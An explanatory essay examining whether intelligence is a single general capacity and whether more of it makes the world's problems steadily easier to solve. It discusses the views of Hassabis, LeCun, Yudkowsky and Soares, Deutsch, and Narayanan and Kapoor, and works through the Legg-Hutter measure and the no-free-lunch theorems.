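# General intelligence as an all-purpose problem solver: whether advanced AI would make the world's problems steadily easier to solve

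## What is being claimed, and the terms needed

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to work as a general problem solver, with each gain in a system's intelligence making disease, poverty, scientific questions and government somewhat easier to deal with. The best-known version of this expectation is a slogan from DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. After the sale, as IBTimes UK reported, Hassabis said that DeepMind was building machines able to learn many kinds of task, and he summed up its mission as "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". He has since told Fortune the founding story in much the same words. The company, now called Google DeepMind, gives a milder version on its website, that AI benefits everyone and helps with humanity's biggest challenges.

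The slogan contains two claims. "Solve intelligence" presupposes the unity claim, that intelligence is a single capacity which, once built, applies to problems in any domain. "Solve everything else" adds the tractability claim, that more intelligence makes the world's problems steadily easier to solve.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose that intelligence is one capacity but is not enough to solve many problems. A single machine could then master oncology, tax law and plumbing, and cancer patients would still wait years for the results of clinical trials, because a trial has to follow people for as long as the disease takes. Or suppose that intelligence only comes in specialised pieces. Engineers could still solve one problem after another by building a system for each, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This would take more work, because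 every new domain would need its own effort and success in one would give little reason to expect success in the next.

### Two uses of the Swiss army knife

Writers on intelligence often use the Swiss army knife as a metaphor, but they use it to mean opposite things. In popular writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), it stands for one tool that does every job. DWealth News' *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* likens AGI to "a gigantic Swiss Army knife where every tool was a high-quality tool". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes a "multitalented" system that could win strategy games, diagnose diseases and analyse poetry, beside a picture captioned "A general knife".

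Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, use the Swiss Army knife as a metaphor for a mind made of many specialized parts. Steven Pinker used it in 1994 to propose that the mind is a collection of instincts, each adapted to a problem that mattered in human evolution, rather than a general-purpose computer. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) quotes the passage. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, instead use a screwdriver and a saw, each of which is useless for the other's job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* contrasts the knife with the "all-purpose problem solver" of early AI research, whereas writers on AGI use the knife to describe something close to that problem solver.

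A Swiss Army knife fits both readings because it is a single tool that can be carried everywhere, but also a set of specialized tools, including a corkscrew that cannot cut wood. Some critics of the evolutionary account prefer to compare the mind to the human hand, according to Scientific American's *Human cognition is more than a legacy of our Paleolithic past*, since a hand is one implement that can poke, prod, pull and push. The hand probably better illustrates the claim that intelligence is a single, general ability.

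The confusion over the image obscures a real distinction between one mechanism that does all the problem-solving and a package of many mechanisms. Such a package can solve a very wide range of problems. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist whom Cosmides and Tooby take as a forerunner, thought that people behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts. So a wide range of abilities, in a person or a machine, does not by itself establish the unity claim.

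### Domains and degrees of generality

A domain is a family of problems that share a structure and a body of knowledge, such as chess, protein folding or diplomacy. Cosmides and Tooby, in *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, explain the word as "the topic", and their examples include foods and navigation. For Samuels, a domain-specific mechanism serves a restricted class of problems, as a mechanism for vision does, while a mind can use a domain-general mechanism on many kinds of problems. Nobody has a rule for where one domain stops and the next begins, so any count of the domains a system covers depends partly on who is counting. A serious player of chess or Go would count them as two domains, while someone comparing board games with diplomacy would see them as closer to one.

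General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of domains, and it comes in degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, illustrate this with game-playing programs in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. Deep Blue, IBM's program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play even checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the game of Go, could also learn to play excellent chess and Atari video games, but they could not go to a shop and buy milk. Humans are far more general than either. Our ancestors never had to fly or dive to the ocean floor, but people have designed machines that carry them faster than a falcon and deeper than a sperm whale.

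Yudkowsky and Soares propose judging a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be quicker on her three routes, but Beth will do better everywhere else, and she could also find a way round the rush hour or help to lay out the streets of another town. In this view, generality means having knowledge in a form that carries over to new tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no mature formal theory of generality exists, and that they do not know how to quantify environments and challenges in a way that would let them measure it.

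Universal intelligence is a much stronger idea, and it does have a formal definition. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by how well it achieves its goals across all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could in principle simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. Universal intelligence is an ideal because no finite system does well in all of these environments.

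People who argue about generality often confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, or accuse each other of doing so. In December 2025 Hassabis wrote that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, had confused the two. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote in reply, takes Hassabis to mean a third thing, the capacity to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. The paper denies that humans have that capacity either. This third definition sets no limit on resources, whereas general intelligence in the ordinary sense is a matter of degree and concerns what a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has.

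AGI is roughly a machine whose general intelligence equals or exceeds a human's. The term caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who felt that projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed their field, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* More precise definitions differ. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* treats the essential property as transfer, the ability to apply competence to new tasks and domains without fresh training for each. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind grade breadth and depth separately. On their scale, as Cuéllar and colleagues summarise it, a system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, expert above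 90%, virtuoso above 99% and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is therefore superhuman at Go but doesn't reach any of these levels at other tasks. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in nature.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort such definitions by whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether "the tasks" means everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or everything important that humans can do. The definition in OpenAI's charter is about doing tasks, specifically work that people pay for. A company could in principle meet it with a very large bundle of specialised programs, which would be no evidence for or against the unity claim.

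Descriptions of what AI can do go out of date quickly. Scientific American reported in 2024 that ChatGPT and Gemini ranked as "emerging" on the DeepMind scale, about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

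AI systems still have uneven capability profiles, often called "jagged", meaning that they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look similar. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI for an extreme case of this. It also takes up her objection to the assumption that AI moves along a single line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence.

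### Two senses of "tractable"

In computer science, a problem is tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Goldfeder and colleagues mean this when they point out that classical planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. In ordinary speech, a problem is tractable if people can make progress on it with the time, money and cooperation they can get.

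The tractability claim concerns the practical sense, and a problem can be tractable in one sense but not the other. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm guaranteed to give the shortest tour of any set of cities, yet delivery firms plan good routes every day. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that the worst-case results do not make planning impossible in practice. Conversely, it is easy to work out from a list which children in a district still need a measles vaccination, but reaching them may require roads, refrigerators and their parents' trust.

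The claim can be stated more precisely using an idea from economics. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed talking about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do about the marginal returns to labour, land and capital. These returns are how much faster or better a task gets done when whoever is doing it is made somewhat more intelligent. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) prints an extract in which he gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, it gains little from hiring more pilots, because planes are the bottleneck, the resource that limits the whole result.

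The tractability claim is that the marginal returns to intelligence stay high for most of the problems people care about, even when intelligence is already abundant. This is much stronger than the claim that intelligence helps. Someone could believe that the next gain in intelligence will greatly improve medicine and that the tenth will do almost nothing. They would then accept that AI is enormously valuable but reject the claim that it would make problems steadily easier to solve.

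### Who accepts which claim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, combine the two claims in a fourth way, different from those of Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares, and LeCun. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that may transform society and is still normal. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that companies build on it and from the spread of those products among users, and he stresses how wide the gap is between models and products. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis does not depend on how clever any one model is, and in a guide on their website, also called AI as Normal Technology, they tell readers who came to agree with them because they were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood the thesis.

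| Who | Unity claim | Tractability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Accepts it: one model could be expert in most fields | Accepts it up to a point: returns are high until something other than intelligence runs short |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Accept it, as a matter of degree | Accept that intelligence is powerful, but expect disaster from it |
| LeCun | Rejects it: human intelligence is specialised, and AI should be too | Expects great benefits, from specialised systems that learn fast |
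| Narayanan and Kapoor | Do not depend on it | Reject it: intelligence is seldom what limits results |

Narayanan and Kapoor's entry under the unity claim needs explaining because they call electricity and the internet "general-purpose". A general-purpose technology is one with uses in most industries. Electricity meets that definition without being intelligent, so comparing AI to it does not commit them to a view on whether intelligence is one capacity or many.

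The rows are also not ordered from optimism to pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the unity claim that LeCun rejects, and they are by far the most alarmed of the four.

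## The case that intelligence is one general capacity

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the claim that intelligence is one general capacity because of what people have done with brains that evolved for something else. Natural selection can build in a skill only if it helped our ancestors, and none of them built skyscrapers or moon rockets, so people must have learned to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that natural selection favoured a broad ability to solve problems, at a time when the hardest engineering job was making a spear. That ability lets people outfly falcons and outdive whales without an instinct for flying or diving.

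Mice can learn their way through a maze, but humans learn stranger and more complicated things and are better at connecting what they know. Beth's map is better than Alice's memorised routes because it contains what all the trips have in common, so learning it improves every trip at once. According to the unity claim, chess, chemistry and diplomacy also have enough in common for one way of learning to work for all of them.

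This is an analogy, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal theory to support it. They think the field is even further from defining generality than from defining intelligence, and they can say only that a more general mind can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. Their evidence from human history shows that people can learn to do things far removed from life in the ancestral world. It doesn't establish that this takes a single general capacity, because a mind made of many specialised parts that work well together might learn just as much.

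### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to give intelligence the mathematical definition it lacked. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for a right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this scheme, because the reward can depend on anything.

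The agent's score is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
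- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity because no short program does.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

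An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, so it halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1024, so the same reward counts 128 times as much in the simpler one. An agent that collects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other adds 0.1 to its score, while an agent that does the reverse adds about 0.0008.

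Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

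The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the rest. A crude program scores higher by recording which actions were rewarded after which observations. This lets it exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Programs that remember more or look further ahead score higher still. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer could run, scores highest. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

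How people would score on this scale is an open question. Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure, remark that much of the human brain is there to process signals from human sense organs, and they wonder whether our score would be all that high compared with some learning algorithms. Their doubt makes the measure harder to use as evidence that human intelligence is general.

The measure also has technical problems. Nobody can calculate K exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they concede that building a practical test is not straightforward. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but even a 20-bit translator can change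 an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that this can change the ranking of two agents, and they had found no elegant solution.

The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* is more critical of the weights. It welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because Legg and Hutter use it to answer the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. They reply that they don't weight all problems equally. This reply works only if the problems people actually face look more like Legg and Hutter's weighted collection than the theorem's equally weighted one.

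Even a perfect version of the measure would not show that intelligence is one capacity. A decathlon also produces a single score, but that doesn't make running, jumping and throwing one ability. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that it doesn't matter how an agent gets its score, so an impossibly large table of ready-made answers or a huge bundle of specialised programs would count as highly intelligent. They define generality but leave open what kind of mechanism could achieve it.

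### Hassabis and the Turing machine

In December 2025 Hassabis defended general intelligence on different grounds, after LeCun called it an illusion on a podcast. His argument draws on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has as much memory as it needs and, in its universal form, can run any program that any other computer can run. In posts quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis wrote that a general system would in theory be "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, are approximate Turing machines. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from.

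Two methods can both solve a problem "given enough time" even though only one is fast enough to be useful. Suppose someone looks for the shortest tour of thirty cities by checking every possible tour, a billion of them a second. The method is certain to work, but it would take about 140 trillion years, ten thousand times the age of the universe. Good algorithms for this particular problem find the answer almost at once.

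The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A universal machine can imitate any other machine, but it usually runs much more slowly than the original. If intelligence includes acting well in the time available, the imitator could be much less intelligent.

The argument would also imply that a home computer from the 1980s is generally intelligent, since it is an approximate Turing machine and could run any program that exists today, given enough time and memory. Nobody would call it generally intelligent, because it doesn't have those programs and can't come up with them. The ability to run any program is therefore not what separates a person from that computer.

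Hassabis said "learning", which is a stronger claim than running programs, but it is false if taken literally. Legg showed this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Given any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a computer can produce a string that the program always gets wrong, by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. So no one program can learn every computable pattern, however much time, memory and data it has. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a predictor that converges on the right answer for every computable pattern by mixing together all computable hypotheses, but no computer can run that mixture exactly.

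In practice this does little to weaken Hassabis's position, since nobody is likely to meet a problem designed to defeat their own brain. Legg's other result is a more serious challenge. Some programs can learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity, but a program that can learn all the very complex ones must be very complex itself. A powerful general learner therefore has to start out with a great deal already in it, whether from evolution, its designers or earlier training. This counts against the hope that a single general capacity comes down to one short, elegant algorithm, though it doesn't rule out such a capacity.

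Hassabis has a better argument that doesn't depend on Turing machines. LeCun had pointed out that people play chess badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough positions in their heads. Hassabis replied that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same evidence. This kind of evidence could support the claim that intelligence is one general capacity, because it concerns what a limited brain has learned in a limited time.

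### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, also begins with universal computers but adds a step about software. On hardware, he argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which people can use technology to extend. He therefore rejects the fear that we would be to AGIs as insects are to us.

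Taken alone, this has the same weakness as Hassabis's argument. Deutsch uses the software step to explain what the home computer lacks. His answer is the ability to create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks this works by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He thinks early humans already needed this ability in order to copy one another. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Bayesian updating, the standard way of adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in, can choose among the guesses a learner already has, but on Deutsch's view it can't produce a new one.

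In *David Deutsch: Knowledge Creation and The Human Race*, a 2023 interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch uses the campfire to show how much this ability adds. Bombardier beetles squirt boiling water at their enemies, which could have evolved in small steps because squirting cold water is somewhat useful and warm water is a bit better. Half a campfire is useless, so evolution couldn't reach a whole one in the same way. Many species would have benefited from fire, but none evolved a way to make it, whereas a person can imagine the finished fire and work towards it.

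Yudkowsky and Soares think generality comes in degrees, but Deutsch thinks there is a threshold. He says of an AGI that "once it can do the basic thing, it can do everything". In his view, all people are past the threshold and so can in principle understand whatever anyone else can, which is why he calls them universal explainers.

An obvious objection is that people differ so much in ability. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel cited a literacy survey in which between 21 and 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level, unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes, if they had first acquired the right knowledge and culture. Because so many people were affected, Deutsch thought the cause had to be software, just as someone who never gets round to learning Mandarin has nothing wrong with his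 brain. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unmeasured trait that leads parents to treat them alike.

That could be so, but the same reply would work against almost any evidence of inherited differences. Patel was right to press Deutsch on it, and Deutsch doesn't really need it. Two computers can run all the same programs even if one is a hundred times faster, and people could likewise be able to understand the same things in principle while inheriting large differences in how quickly they learn. But "in principle" then leaves out much of what anyone wants to know about a mind, including what it can work out in a lifetime.

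In a TED talk, Deutsch (2005) proposed carving two sentences on stone tablets, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". He is optimistic that problems are soluble because, if the laws of physics allow something, only a lack of knowledge can stop people from doing it. For example, a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system looks empty but contains a million tons of matter, which would be plenty for a space station if we knew how to turn hydrogen into the other elements. But he told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that he expects deeper theories always to reveal deeper problems, so there will always be more to solve.

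He also does not promise that anyone will find the solutions in time. He argues that our ancestors had minds as capable as ours for hundreds of thousands of years and made almost no progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If he is right about that, a fully general intelligence can leave its problems unsolved for a very long time.

Deutsch was unimpressed by the AI of 2023 and told Ravikant that it was improving, if anything, in the opposite direction from AGI. A better chess program considers fewer possibilities at each move, while an AGI would consider possibilities that nobody had foreseen. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David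 Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In a February 2026 Comment in the journal *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to computer science, argued that large language models (LLMs) already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They use a less demanding but common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system needs ability in several domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). It doesn't need to be perfect, master everything, work the way a brain does or surpass human beings, because no individual person meets all of those conditions.

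They don't offer a decisive test. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his colleagues want to judge machines in the same way, as the evidence builds up. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their three tiers:

| Tier | What it takes | Had LLMs reached it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
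| Expert level | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

In a direct experiment on the first tier, other researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. As for the third tier, the comment came out before AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Few people ever do anything comparable, so by the comment's reasoning, general intelligence never required the third tier.

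Several philosophers objected on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession. Tim Maudlin revived the example of a giant look-up table that could answer any typed question as well as a person. He argued that nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in giving good answers. He also thinks it is reasonable to ask where the answers came from. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but not in a shop where skilled people have spent years making imitations.

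Maudlin's point matters little for whether a machine can help with oncology and tax law, because only its answers count there, and nobody could build his table anyway. But he has a point about the claim that intelligence is one capacity, because that claim is about what produces the answers, and high marks in many subjects could come from one capacity or from a very large number of separate ones.

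Daniel Story thought the definition had shifted during the argument. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies by calling it biased to expect a machine to do the physical things humans do.

They respond to the fact that LLMs need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess players, but if generality is a matter of learning, as Yudkowsky and Soares hold, a tenfold difference in learning speed matters a good deal. The tiers mostly describe what LLMs can already do. Hassabis has strong commercial reasons to agree with the comment, but a few weeks earlier he had said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

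In their comment, Chen and his colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody has it, which they call coherent and interesting but set aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on AI, holds that view.

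## The case that all intelligence is specialised

LeCun thinks that evolution gave people the abilities our species needed to survive, and that we mistake these abilities for general intelligence because they cover nearly everything we do. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he points out that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat them at chess, which shouldn't be possible if human intelligence were general. People also used to make careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, and characters in science fiction tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, but both tasks turned out to be easy for computers.

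LeCun develops the argument in a paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people who call humans general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly, or that a person can train for almost any occupation. They consider both ideas circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Robots struggle to walk across a cluttered room, which people find easy, yet computers easily play chess, which people find hard. We would expect this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, if evolution had shaped our ability to walk over a very long time but had never shaped our ability to play chess.

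### Chess and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, isn't actually good at chess. Good programs beat him easily, and writing one is no longer particularly difficult, so his play is impressive only compared with that of other people.

The example proves that the best human play falls far below what is possible, but not that human intelligence is specialised, because a mind that could learn almost anything to a middling standard would also lose to a chess computer. It also doesn't rebut Hassabis's point that people invented chess.

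Goldfeder and colleagues also claim, more boldly, that people feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. This may well be true, but it is hard to test, since nobody can give an example of a thought that people are unable to have. Chess, logarithms and bat echolocation are poor examples of blind spots, because people understand all three well enough to have built machines that do them.

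Human vision depends heavily on assumptions about what pictures are like, and we don't notice those assumptions until a picture breaks them. If somebody shuffled the pixels in a collection of cat and dog photographs, using the same shuffle for every picture, the pictures would still contain all their original information, but a person would see only noise. A learning program that ignores which pixels are neighbours would do exactly as well on the shuffled pictures as on the originals. Even so, a person who suspected a shuffle could write a program to look for it, so human thought may not have the same limits as human eyesight.

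### How many problems there are

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt Hassabis's claim that brains are approximate Turing machines. They argue that even if he were right, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting even very simple images into two groups. A grid of ten by ten dots, each black or white, can show 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A sorting rule has to give an answer for every pattern, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes one bit per pattern, which would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. The number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power 1.3 × 10³⁰. The eye takes in far more than a hundred dots, so the number of possible rules for sorting what it sees is larger still.

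This is a good answer to Hassabis if he meant literally that a brain can learn anything computable. But the same arithmetic applies to every computer, including any machine LeCun might build, so it can't show that people are more specialised than some other kind of mind. Nearly all of these rules are also long, patternless lists of arbitrary answers that nobody has ever needed. How general people are depends on how many of the problems that come up they can learn to solve, and counting functions doesn't measure that.

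### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also rely on a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, citing the version David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search, which means trying inputs one at a time to find the one with the best score, as a surveyor might measure spots in a landscape to find the lowest point. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to inputs, all search methods that never try the same input twice do equally well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) points out that, on this average, a method that heads downhill finds low ground no better than one that heads uphill.

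In 1996, Wolpert had published a matching result about learning. When performance is averaged over every function that could have produced the data, all learning methods are equally good at predicting cases they haven't seen.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the outputs for the first two inputs and has to guess the third. The table shows the guesses of a learner that always repeats the second output, and its last two columns give two ways of assigning probabilities to the functions.

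| The three outputs | Guess for the third | Right? | Equal probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Copying is right for four of the eight functions, and so is every other rule. Exactly two functions fit any pair of outputs the learner sees, and they differ only in the third output, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four possible pairs, so every rule is right for four functions.

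Larger problems work the same way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible outputs.

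LeCun told Manyika that these theorems are why there can never be a completely general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues use them to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that "general learning" is meaningless until someone specifies which tasks are likely to come up.

That conclusion is right, but it doesn't favour specialists. If all functions were equally likely, a specialist program that had studied a hundred thousand proteins would do no better than chance on the next one, because it could infer nothing about that protein from the others. AlphaFold works, so the problems it faces can't be an equal mixture of all possible problems. If its designers can assume that proteins have some regularities, designers of a general learner can ask what they can assume about the world as a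 whole.

### Why a general learner can still beat chance

The standard reply to the theorem is that our world favours some functions over others. In the last column of the table, the two constant functions, which give the same output every time, each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six each have 1/12. Copying the second output is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3. The whole gain comes from cases where the first two outputs agree. After two 0s, the third output is 0 with probability 3/4, but after a 0 and a 1, it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

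Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems resemble the unequal mixture. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. When every string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, hardly any have a pattern, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The theorem's equal mixture therefore consists almost entirely of problems that nobody could learn. Real data, by contrast, can usually be shortened a great deal.

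Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks share this preference for simple patterns. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on the images. Such a network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was false for these images. It still predicted well, and they could explain nearly all of its success by its preference for simple solutions.

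They also gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. GPT-2, an older model, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences even before training, when its settings were still random.

The experiment with the tables is the best evidence here for general learning, because the network had to work far outside the domain it was built for. It still falls short of establishing the unity claim, because sorting rows of a table into categories is a narrow task, and a network that does this well may still perform worse than one built for tables. But it undermines the common argument that the no-free-lunch theorem implies every domain needs its own learner.

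Search depends on a different kind of structure. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if, and only if, shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. They also extend the result to unequal probabilities. In the table's unequal mixture, shuffling the inputs never changes a function's probability, so someone looking for a 1 gains nothing by trying one input before another. A searcher needs position to matter, as it does in a landscape, where low ground is usually next to other low ground. Shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern, and Igel and Toussaint think that few problems of practical interest would keep their structure if shuffled this way.

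### Why expect the world to be simple?

Wolpert doesn't regard any of this as a refutation. He uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and never claimed that all problems are equally likely. He argues that knowing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which method to use. Suppose the two alternating functions, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, have a probability of 1/4 each and the others have 1/12 each. Copying the second output to predict the third is then right only a third of the time, while predicting the opposite is right two thirds of the time.

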